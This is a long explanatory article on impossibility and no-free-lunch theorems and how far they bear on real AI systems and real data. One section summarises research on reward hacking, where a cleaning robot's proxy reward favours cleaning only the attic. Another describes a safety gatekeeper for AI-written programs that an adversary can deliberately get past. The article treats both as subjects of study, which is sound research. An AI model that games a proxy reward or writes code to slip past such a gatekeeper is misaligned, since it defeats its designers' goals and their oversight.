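# When impossibility theorems about all programs, environments or policies apply to real AI systems

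## What "for all" means in an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method, checker or reward of a stated kind can do a stated thing. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty such results that bear on artificial intelligence, though it marks several as unproven. One well-known example is that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Another is that no learning method beats guessing on average over all possible problems.

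Both sentences contain "every" or "all". The set this word ranges over is the theorem's domain, which may consist of programs, environments, problems or policies (rules for how an agent acts). Real AI systems involve only part of such a domain, because people design or train them for particular purposes. A theorem can therefore be correct without settling whether a given system will ever fail in the way the theorem describes. To find out, one has to look in the proof for the failing case, which is the particular program, problem or policy on which a given method goes wrong.

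### Every checker fails on some program

The standard example is the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs for ever. It is undecidable, which means that no program gives the right answer in every case. A program can be modelled as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Turing machines can carry out any algorithm that a modern computer can.

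Textbooks usually credit Turing's 1936 paper with the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. According to *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024), the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper. Turing proved that some closely related problems are undecidable, such as whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the familiar proof for halting in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

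The theorem has the form "for every checker there is a program on which it fails". It is easy to hear this as "there is a program on which every checker fails", which is a different claim and a false one. The order of the quantifiers ("for every", "there is") makes the difference. Every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. With $C$ standing for checkers and $p$ for programs together with their inputs:

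$$\forall C\ \exists p:\ C \text{ fails on } p \quad \text{(true)} \qquad\qquad \exists p\ \forall C:\ C \text{ fails on } p \quad \text{(false)}$$

Valmari's *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) considers checkers that reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and whose "yes" and "no" are always correct. Any such checker $C_1$ has a failing case $p_1$, a program on which it replies "I don't know", since otherwise it would solve the halting problem. But $p_1$ either halts or it doesn't, so some checker $C_2$ gives the correct answer on $p_1$ and otherwise runs $C_1$. $C_2$ must also have a failing case $p_2$, on which $C_1$ fails too. Repeating this step shows that every checker has infinitely many failing cases. No single program is a failing case for all checkers, because any checker that fails on a given program can be patched to answer it correctly.

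A checker can also be patched for many programs at once. Only finitely many programs have a thousand characters or fewer, so a finite table holds the right answers for all of them, and a checker with that table built in makes no mistakes on programs up to that size. But as Valmari notes, such a table exists even if nobody knows what to write in it.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and must refuse any that would ever "open the safe". One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. If one trivial gatekeeper approves the program and another refuses it, one of them must be right. The program therefore does not defeat every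 gatekeeper, but nobody can currently prove which of these two is right.

### Functions, complexity and policies

In theorems about learning, "for all" covers problems instead of programs. A learning problem here is an unknown function. The learner sees the correct outputs for some inputs and has to predict the rest. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a toy example in which the inputs and outputs are both the numbers 0 to 18. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes.

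The three observations fit $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion). Exactly one in nineteen of these sends 0 to 0, the answer most people would give, and the same fraction sends 0 to 9. One that sends 0 to 9 is the cubic $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, with the remainder taken after division by 19, and it fits the data as perfectly as $f(x)=x$ does. The data don't favour the straight line, so choosing it depends on an inductive bias, which is a learner's preference for some patterns over others before it has seen the data.

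The obvious defence of the straight line is that it is simpler, and Kolmogorov complexity is one way to define "simpler". An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that among all strings of $n$ bits, the share with complexity $n-k$ or less is at most $2^{1-k}$. So at most one string in 512 has a description even ten bits shorter than itself. A theorem that averages over all strings, or over all functions, therefore averages mostly over ones with no pattern.

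In theorems about reward, the domain is a set of policies. A policy gives an agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. A reward function scores what happens, and the value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, often with later rewards counting for less. Designers typically train an agent on a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward they care about. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the robot earns a point only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, but lower on the true reward, 1 to 2. A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in strictly opposite order, as they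 do here. If the robot also earned a point for the bedroom, the pair would not be hackable, at least as long as the robot could choose only which rooms to clean.

### How the proofs produce a failing case

Proofs about all programs, problems or policies tend to get their failing cases in one of four ways.

Some impossibility theorems *average over a symmetric set*. If every function from the nineteen-number example counts equally, any learner's guess for 0 is right for one function in nineteen. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning rest on this kind of count. They show that there must be many failing cases, but they don't identify one, and a function drawn at random from the set will look like noise.

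Some impossibility proofs embed a known hard problem in a program. In Pérez-Acle's version, the program amounts to "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", so it is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper that could clear all the safe programs of this form, and no unsafe ones, could also certify exactly the puzzles that have no solution, which no program can do. This computable translation of puzzles into programs is called a reduction. Rice's theorem, which extends undecidability from halting to every non-trivial question about the function a program computes, can be proved this way.

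In a self-reference argument, the failing case is a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Hamkins and Nenu give the halting version in one paragraph. The program is built to defeat one particular checker, so a different checker may well handle it.

*Small changes to a policy.* Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy again rewards the attic and the bedroom, which made an unhackable pair with the true reward in the earlier example, but the robot can now also choose how often it cleans each room. It could clean only the attic, half the time, or only the kitchen, every time. The attic policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0) but lower on the true reward (0.5 against 1), so the pair is now hackable. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that if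 an agent can adjust those frequencies slightly in any direction, some adjustment raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. With a finite set of policies, these small adjustments aren't available, and there are always unhackable pairs of rewards that don't rank all policies identically.

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the theorems differently, by the kind of obstacle the method faces: deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs or intractability. They put both the halting problem and Rice's theorem under deduction. That grouping is reasonable as logic, but in practice a program that starts by running a hard puzzle is quite different from one that does the opposite of what its checker predicts.

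### The actual universe as a special case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, gave a general reply to theorems of this sort in *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, a short essay on Arbital, which was a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. He uses "no free lunch" loosely, for proofs that some problem is unsolvable in general. In his example, for every universe in which an action gains you $5, there is another in which the same action loses you $5, so no strategy is good across all universes. Yudkowsky answers that we live in only one of these universes, and that it is a special case because it is "low-entropy", meaning far more ordered and predictable than a universe with its atoms placed at random.

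The essay gives two examples, protein folding and the halting problem. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is, roughly speaking, NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. Cells don't have such a method either. Some proteins never reach their lowest-energy shape, and organisms rely on the ones that fold reliably. In the halting example, people can choose particular machines that do halt, or consider only computations that finish within a quadrillion steps.

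The $5 story is about which world we happen to be in, whereas the halting example depends on someone being free to choose the programs. An engineer writing software has that freedom, but Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has to judge whatever programs it is given. The closest it can come to choosing them is to refuse every program it cannot show to be safe, which means refusing some safe ones.

Yudkowsky's title includes the word "often", and the essay gives a counterexample: the second law of thermodynamics, which is also a kind of no-free-lunch theorem, prohibits perpetual motion machines in our universe. Yudkowsky does not explain why this theorem still applies, but the order of the quantifiers suggests an answer. The second law ranges over machines while holding the physics of our universe fixed, so it covers every engine that anyone could build. The $5 theorem ranges over universes, so its conclusion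 need not hold in a particular one.

The essay closes by testing impossibility arguments against human intelligence. Human intelligence works in the real world, so no theorem can rule out an intelligence that works at least that well. An argument that uses such a theorem to conclude that machine intelligence in general is impossible must be flawed, because the same reasoning would apply to a human brain considered as a physical system.

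This test applies to an argument made in 2017 by François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem as showing that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that a predictor that treats all sequences of coin tosses as equally likely will see a thousand heads in a row and still put the chance of tails at one half. He granted that humans would do badly in a universe where this was the right way to predict, but argued that neither people nor their machines have to cope with that universe.

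Another response is to accept the conclusion for humans too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way", and that a definition of general AI covering literally anything computable is infeasible because of the no free lunch theorem. This position is consistent, but it gives up any contrast between machines and people. The paper instead proposes aiming for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Yann LeCun, one of the coauthors, had already debated this publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's report, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but maintained that brains are general in the sense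 that they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Neither disputes the theorem, but they disagree about what "general" should mean.

But the test works only against a theorem that someone has used to rule out something people already do. A proof that no machine can decide halting for every program passes the test, because no person can do that either. The test also doesn't apply to abilities beyond the human level.

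### What to ask of each theorem

A one-line summary of a theorem can leave out the assumption that matters most. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, describes a no-go theorem as a conflict between a goal and a set of assumptions, any of which one might give up instead of the goal. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time combine only trivially with the internal symmetries of particles, and physicists largely stopped trying to combine them in any other way. Within seven years three separate groups had combined them non-trivially, in what is now called supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had assumed, without listing it as a condition, that a Lie algebra represents the symmetries. The three groups had used something more general without quite realising it.

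To apply an impossibility theorem to a real system, a reader needs to identify the theorem's domain, including any unstated part of it, then what the failing case looks like, and then whether anything in practice could produce or select that case. For Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, the domain is every program in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time. The failing case is a program that has an unsolved puzzle in front of the forbidden act, or one that consults the gatekeeper and does the reverse. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on self-referential adversaries, and found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". Random generation seldom produces such a program, but someone who wants to get past the gatekeeper can write one deliberately.

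## No-free-lunch theorems and how averaging over all problems produces them

A no-free-lunch theorem is a proof that all methods of some kind do equally well on average over some set of problems. The methods may be learners, or search algorithms that look for a point where an unknown function has a high or low value. The proofs are short and depend almost entirely on which functions are included in the average.

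### Counting the functions that fit the data

Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and a learner has seen the correct labels of $m$ inputs. Each of the remaining $n-m$ inputs could have any of the $k$ labels, so $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. Now pick one unseen input and fix its label. The other $n-m-1$ unseen inputs are still free, so exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of the fitting functions have that label there. This is true of every label, so each one is correct for the same fraction of the fitting functions:

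$$\frac{k^{n-m-1}}{k^{n-m}}=\frac{1}{k}$$

However a learner arrives at its prediction, the prediction is right for one fitting function in $k$.

In the nineteen-number example from Ebtekar and colleagues, $n=k=19$ and $m=3$, so $19^{15}$ of the $19^{16}$ fitting functions give each possible answer at 0. More data doesn't help, because even after eighteen observations nineteen functions still fit, one for each possible answer at the last input.

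The same paper turns the example into a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function, and survives the day if its function sends that day's input to itself. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population was spread evenly over all functions, then only one in nineteen of the survivors gets through the fourth day, which is the same survival rate as on the first. Selection can improve on chance only if some functions were more common than others to begin with. (The count also works when the "inputs" are whole learning problems met in the past, so experience with other problems doesn't get around it.)

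David Wolpert proved a much more general theorem of this type in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). The theorem concerns error on inputs outside the training data, since a learner can memorise the ones it has seen.

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, uses the name "no free lunch" for a worst-case theorem instead. For every learner that sees fewer than half as many examples as there are possible inputs, there is a yes-or-no task that it fails and some other learner solves. Failing means having at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of one in eight or worse.

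The worst-case form follows from the average one. Suppose each of $2m$ inputs is labelled by a coin toss. A learner with $m$ examples has seen at most half of these inputs, and on the others it is wrong half the time, so its expected error is at least a quarter. Since that is an average over all labellings, at least one labelling gives an expected error of a quarter or more. The learner fails on that labelling, but another learner can solve it by ignoring the data and always outputting those labels.

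The average form describes performance on a typical function drawn uniformly from all functions. The worst-case form shows that every learner has at least one bad task, but not how common such tasks are. A task that is bad for one learner needn't be bad for another.

### The search version

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version for search. There is a finite set of points, and an unknown function gives each point one of finitely many values. At each step the algorithm picks a point it hasn't visited before, using only the points and values seen so far. Any measure of performance is allowed as long as it depends only on the sequence of values seen, such as the lowest value found in $m$ steps. Write $Y(f,m,a)$ for the first $m$ values that algorithm $a$ sees on function $f$, and $c$ for the performance measure. Then for any two algorithms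 $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_f c\big(Y(f,m,a)\big)=\sum_f c\big(Y(f,m,b)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all functions from the points to the values. One would expect an algorithm that climbs towards higher values to beat one that descends, if the aim is to find a maximum. Averaged over all functions, it doesn't.

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) gives an intuitive explanation of this result, which it credits to Joseph Culberson. Choosing a function at random from the set of all functions is like rolling a die for each point's value when the algorithm first visits it. The rolls don't depend on where the algorithm looks, so no way of choosing points can be better than another.

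Four points that each take the value 0 or 1 give 16 possible functions, few enough to check by hand. Suppose the task is to find a 0, which 15 of the functions contain. An algorithm finds one at the first look on 8 of those functions, at the second on 4, at the third on 2 and at the fourth on 1, whatever order it visits the points in. Every algorithm therefore takes 26 looks over the 15 functions, or about 1.73 on average. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, ran all 24 fixed orders on the 16 functions and found the expected symmetry. Some orders did consistently better than others on new test sets that Sroka built by adding and subtracting the original functions.

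Two algorithms can have the same average performance but quite different risks. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm could beat another by a wide margin on a few functions, offset those wins by losing narrowly on many others, and never lose by a wide margin. A designer who cares about the worst outcome could reasonably prefer the first algorithm.

### Sets that are closed under permutation

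Averaging over some smaller sets of functions also produces a no-free-lunch result. A set of functions is closed under permutation if, for each function in it, the set also contains every function made by rearranging the same values among the input points. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that when all functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally by every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This result is now called the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem.

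The four functions that have a single 1 among four points form a closed set, and every algorithm needs 2.5 looks on average to find the 1. If we remove the function that has its 1 at the last point, an algorithm that checks that point last needs only 2 looks on average, while one that checks it first needs 3.

Closure is enough for the theorem because searching a closed set is like turning over cards from a shuffled deck. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that even if an algorithm knows how many of the unvisited points have each value, every arrangement of those values is still equally likely.

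In practice some functions are more likely than others. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that the theorem then holds exactly when each function has the same probability as every function made by rearranging its values among the inputs. Other researchers found this condition independently. If the values are heights on a map, a range of smooth hills must be exactly as likely as any one random arrangement of the same heights.

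Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions…*, gives an equivalent condition based on what a search has seen so far. The theorem applies exactly when, given the values already seen, all unvisited points are equally likely to have any particular value. Streeter's examples come from genetic algorithms, which search by altering and recombining strings called chromosomes and scoring the results. Under the theorem's condition, two chromosomes that share 98 per cent of their material are no more likely to have similar scores than two that share 2 per cent.

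In another example, someone scores a thousand chromosomes from each of two families, each defined by a fixed pattern at the start of the string. The first family averages 0.7 and the second 0.3. A person who accepts the theorem's assumption must treat this difference as an extraordinary coincidence and have no preference when betting on which family will produce the next high score. Most people would bet on the first family, which means rejecting the assumption.

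### How many sets are closed

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, counted the closed sets. Two functions are reshufflings of each other exactly when they use each value equally often. The functions therefore fall into classes according to how often they use each value, and a closed set has to contain either all of a class or none of it. With $|X|$ points and $|Y|$ values, the number of classes is

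$$\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|},$$

and the number of non-empty closed sets is 2 to the power of that number, minus 1.

A function from two bits to one bit has four input points (00, 01, 10 and 11) and two possible values. The formula gives five classes, grouped by whether the function outputs 1 at zero, one, two, three or four points. These classes contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 functions, 16 in total. Choosing which classes to include gives $2^5-1=31$ non-empty closed sets. The 16 functions have $2^{16}-1=65{,}535$ non-empty subsets, so about one in 2,100 is closed. With three input bits, the share is about $10^{-74}$.

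Igel and Toussaint say that someone interested in only some of the possible functions escapes the theorem "with a probability close to one", but this result depends heavily on their condition that the set is chosen uniformly from all subsets. McDermott quotes Darrell Whitley and Jean-Paul Watson's objection that any particular set has a tiny probability under such a draw, including whatever set of applications one might care about. Nobody picks problems by drawing at random from all sets of functions, so the result doesn't show that the theorem almost never applies in practice. Assuming such a draw is the same kind of mistake as assuming that all functions are equally likely.

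The random draw is misleading in another way too. A set drawn like this contains about half of all functions, selected without any pattern, so most of its members look like noise. As the number of points grows, the set becomes less likely to be exactly closed, but the averages over it also get closer to the averages over all functions. Two algorithms chosen beforehand will therefore do almost equally well on it, even though the theorem's condition fails.

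### Why practical problem classes are rarely closed

Igel and Toussaint anticipated part of this objection. They noted that the number of closed sets is still large in absolute terms, and that these might happen to be the sets that matter. Their better argument is about the structure of real problems and doesn't depend on sets being drawn at random.

In most practical problems, some pairs of points are neighbours, such as two delivery routes that differ by one swap, and others aren't. Reshuffling ignores this. Suppose the best possible solution in a certain field is never right next to the worst. Reshuffling any function from that field can put them side by side, producing a function outside the field, so the field's problems are not closed under permutation.

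Limiting the number of local minima, which are points whose neighbours are all worse, has the same effect. On two-bit strings, where neighbours differ in one bit, the function that is 0 at 00 and 11 and 1 elsewhere has two local minima, the most possible. The function that is 0 at 10 and 11 and 1 elsewhere has none, because its two 0s are neighbours. Each function is a reshuffling of the other, so a class that includes the second but excludes the first isn't closed under reshuffling.

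McDermott gives an example from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With his six cities, the shortest tour has length 6 and the longest has length 32. Swapping two consecutive cities in the shortest tour gives one of six neighbouring tours, each of length 8. If we exchange the values of the shortest and longest tours, the original shortest tour has length 32 and its neighbours still have length 8. Each neighbour keeps four of the original tour's six legs, and each leg appears in four of the neighbours. If distances are non-negative, the neighbours' lengths must therefore add up to at least $4\times 32=128$. But they add up to $6\times 8=48$, so no map fits these lengths and the reshuffled function is not a travelling salesman problem. The abstract of *Conditions that Obviate the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes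 checks like this one as "often simple" for common combinatorial problems.

Streeter has a more general argument, based on Kolmogorov complexity. With 32-byte inputs and one-byte values, a very short program can use all the values about equally often, for example by taking the remainder after division by 256. That function has so many reshufflings that there aren't enough short programs to compute them all. A set of every function whose program is below some length limit therefore isn't closed under reshuffling if the limit is high enough to admit the remainder function and no higher than about $9.26\times10^{77}$ bits. For comparison, Streeter puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{80}$.

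This exempts short functions from the theorem but doesn't make them easy to search. McDermott describes an "almost no free lunch" theorem, due to Droste, Jansen and Wegener, under which every function where an algorithm beats random search has a counterpart of similar complexity where random search does better. A simple way to make a misleading function is to take a well-behaved one and swap the values of its best and worst points. The new function takes hardly any longer to describe, but following the trend towards better values now leads to the worst point. Whether real problems are simple in a way that helps search is an empirical question that counting programs can't settle.

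### How large the advantage is

Failing the closure condition guarantees only that some two algorithms differ on some performance measure, as the proof that closure is necessary shows. Suppose a function $f$ is more likely than one of its reshufflings $g$. Let algorithm $a$ visit the points in a fixed order, and let $b$ visit them in the order that makes $g$ produce the same sequence of values as $f$ produces for $a$. Let the performance measure award 1 for exactly that sequence and 0 for anything else. The expected score of $a$ is then the probability of $f$, and that of $b$ is the probability of $g$, so they differ. But nobody would use this measure in practice, and the difference could be tiny.

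Igel and Toussaint acknowledged that their results "do not quantify any differences" and show only that a "free appetizer" is possible. Streeter also acknowledged not having shown that any algorithm beats random or exhaustive search.

Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, wanted to know how likely two randomly chosen algorithms are to differ at all. If nearly all of them perform identically on a problem set, then looking for a better one is like looking for a needle in a haystack. They studied algorithms that may revisit points, as many practical ones do, and bounded the chance that two such algorithms are indistinguishable. If the search space has $|X|$ points, $\lambda$ of them share the most common value, and the algorithm makes $r$ repeat visits, the bound is

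$$p=\prod_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\lambda+i}{|X|+i}.$$

If half of 100 points share one value, ten repeat visits bring $p$ below 0.2 per cent, so differences between algorithms are nearly certain in this model. But the bound is on the chance of telling two algorithms apart, which can be high even when one has only a negligible advantage.

Their other main result does compare performance. For any distribution over any set of problems, a random search that never repeats a point does at least as well on average as a randomly chosen algorithm that sometimes repeats points, because repeat visits waste steps. Marshall and Hinton conclude that if an algorithm has a good record on one problem set, and a new problem has no known connection to that set, it is better to ignore the record and search at random without repeats. They concede that people usually know something about how two problem sets are related.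 Practical algorithms also aren't random draws from the set of possible algorithms, so the result is most useful as advice to compare them with random search that doesn't repeat points.

### What people wrongly take the theorems to show

Many of the misreadings that McDermott collected come from forgetting what the average covers. The search theorem concerns functions on one fixed set of points, so it doesn't imply that an algorithm that is good at planning routes must be bad at fitting formulas to data, which involves a different search space. Experiments on a handful of problems can't confirm the theorem either. McDermott cites a traffic-simulation study that compared algorithms on 42 experiments, found that their performance varied considerably, and took this as proof of no free lunch. Forty-two problems fall far short of a closed set, and algorithms could rank differently on them whether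 or not the theorem were true.

A general-purpose method such as a genetic algorithm could in principle beat random search in every field that people care about without contradicting the theorems. The losses that balance its gains can fall within those same fields, on scrambled versions of routing and scheduling problems that nobody wants to solve. The method would still be specialised in the theorem's sense, to a large and vaguely defined set of problems that researchers have arrived at by trial and error. Researchers often misread the theorems as showing that every "domain", in the everyday sense of a field of application, needs its own specialised algorithm.

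McDermott disagrees with Wolpert and Macready about whether anyone has to know what that set is. Wolpert and Macready argued that to justify a choice of algorithm, one has to know what structure a class of problems has, not just that it has some, and pick an algorithm that uses it. They supported this with a further theorem showing that algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over all probability distributions on problems, instead of over the problems themselves. Knowing only that the distribution is uneven therefore gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

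McDermott replies that "an algorithm will perform as well as it performs", whatever its user knows. Many people get good results from general-purpose methods without being able to say what their problems have in common.

Both positions are correct, because Wolpert and Macready address what would justify choosing an algorithm in advance, while McDermott addresses how well the chosen algorithm then performs. A method can suit the world's problems even if no one has proved that it does. The theorems rule out proving that a method is superior without assuming anything about which problems it will be used on.

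## Whether structure in real data answers the no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems leave open whether the problems people care about suit the methods they use. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they do, because real data is compressible, whatever the field, and neural networks favour compressible patterns. On this view, the average over all functions has little bearing on practice, because nearly all of those functions are noise.

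### Compressing labels with a trained network

Anyone who can predict labels can also compress them. Suppose two people have the same million photographs, and one wants to send the other a yes-or-no label for each. The sender can transmit a classifier and then corrections to its predictions. If the classifier assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, the correction takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right.

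Random labels almost never have a short description, so no short classifier can predict them. Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Take $n$ examples with labels drawn uniformly from $C$ classes. Write $K(p)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of a classifier $p$ in bits, and $CE(p)$ for its cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. Lower is better, and uniform guessing scores $\ln C$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier satisfies

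$$CE(p)\ \ge\ \ln C-\frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p)+2\log_2 K(p)+\log(1/\delta)+c\Big),$$

where $c$ is a small constant that depends on the programming language. On a million random yes-or-no labels, a classifier 100,000 bits long can save about a tenth of the bits at most, and only by memorising. The theorem covers classifiers chosen after seeing the labels, so on random data a short program can't even fit its own training examples.

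Real labels can often be compressed, unlike most labels drawn uniformly at random. The same team trained networks on tables from the OpenML repository and on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compressed the networks and used them to encode the labels. The total size of each encoding includes the corrections to the network's predictions, the network's parameters and the code that unpacks everything. For the image collections and most of the tables, this total was much smaller than a direct list of the labels, which takes about 166,000 bits for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If the labels were drawn uniformly, the probability of saving even a hundred bits would be below $10^{-29}$.

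The next experiment used convolutional networks, which look for local patterns that can occur anywhere in an image. Goldblum and colleagues gave them tables on subjects such as airline delays, with each column turned into a pixel and zeros filling the gaps. Neighbouring pixels in these "images" have no special relationship, yet the networks still predicted well. A bound based on compressed size accounts for most of their performance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

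$$R(h)\ \le\ \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R(h)$ is the error of classifier $h$ on new examples, $\hat R(h)$ is its training error, and $K(h)$ is its program length in a code that marks where each program ends. This inequality holds for random labels too, but there it is useless, because any short classifier has a high training error. It becomes informative for the tables because the trained networks turned out to be both accurate and compressible, which is a fact about the data as well as the networks.

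A similar bound suggests that nobody has to match the learner to the problem by hand. If someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, Goldblum and colleagues calculate that the chosen model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error, with more than 99 per cent probability. (Their formula as printed gives 2.4.)

Structure can be measured by Rényi entropy as well as by program length. Rényi entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and its exponential is $N$ for $N$ equally likely examples. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, use this entropy to bound overfitting for any learner that ignores the order of its examples, however large the model. They also adapt the no-free-lunch theorem to show that learning needs data on the order of the entropy's exponential. The overfitting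 bound limits only the gap between training error and error on new data, so a learner that does badly on both can satisfy it.

### What networks favour before and after training

Language models tend to repeat themselves, which they might have picked up from repetitive text. To check, Goldblum and colleagues had untrained, randomly initialized versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate sequences of ten binary digits. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only 52 of the 1,024 possible sequences have complexity 5 or less. The untrained networks generated simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained GPT-2 favored simple sequences even more strongly. With sequences of length 100, and 100,000 samples per model, both trained and untrained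 versions again produced simpler sequences than uniform random sampling would.

The ten-symbol test recognises only repetition. It would count the binary digits of pi as complex, although a short program prints them.

The same paper also tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. This result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3 had also been trained on a great deal of human text, so the untrained networks are better evidence about where the preference comes from.

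Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied untrained networks more systematically in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They drew the weights of fully connected networks at random and recorded which yes-or-no function each network computed. According to the summary in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of its compressed length, as measured by the Lempel–Ziv method, a common file-compression technique. How they drew the weights made little difference. A 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, which Ebtekar and colleagues cite, gives some theoretical support. It shows that in wide networks, the functions a much narrower network could also compute occupy a disproportionately large share of the possible weights.

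*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from random Markov chains. In an order-1 chain each symbol depends on the one before it, and in an order-3 chain on the last three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which two of the three earlier symbols make no difference, so the more complex hypothesis always fits. The transformers still learned to predict order-1 sequences from pairs of symbols and order-3 sequences from runs of four, except for one small model that never learned to use the longer runs. Their training included both kinds of chain, so the result shows that transformers can learn to choose the simpler hypothesis, but not that they would do so without that training.

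None of this amounts to a general bias toward short programs. Goldblum and colleagues point out that standard transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many short algorithms, and that they fail on some simple recursive problems.

### Why past success cannot justify the bias

All of this evidence concerns data that people have already collected. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the findings, but they object that any argument from past success assumes that new problems will resemble old ones. David Hume made this point about induction in the eighteenth century. We can suppose without contradiction that the future will differ from the past, and defending induction by citing its past reliability is itself an inference from past to future.

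Ebtekar and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for meta-learning, which means learning from earlier problems how to approach new ones. Suppose there are $N$ problems, each a function from $n$ inputs to $k$ labels, and a learner has seen the complete solutions to the first $m$. There are $k^{(N-m)n}$ ways to assign solutions to the remaining problems, and each of the next problem's $k^n$ possible solutions appears in exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of them. To prove the theorem, they number all the functions, treat predicting which function solves each problem as a single large learning problem, and apply the ordinary counting argument to it.

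With two inputs and two labels there are four possible functions. If a learner biased towards copying succeeds on nine problems because the answer to each is "copy the input", any of the four functions could still be the answer to the tenth. Each is the answer in one of the four possible continuations, just as it would be without the nine successes.

The count gives every sequence of problems equal weight, but few people would bet that way after nine copies in a row. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue that weighting all possibilities equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. David Wolpert had argued that the burden of proof is on an algorithm's user to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is on anyone who assumes a distribution over possible worlds, uniform or not.

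Without the equal weighting, only the weaker worst-case form of the theorem holds, in which every learner fails at some task that another could solve. The meta-learning theorem likewise shows that no bias follows logically from experience, but not that the next problem will probably look like noise.

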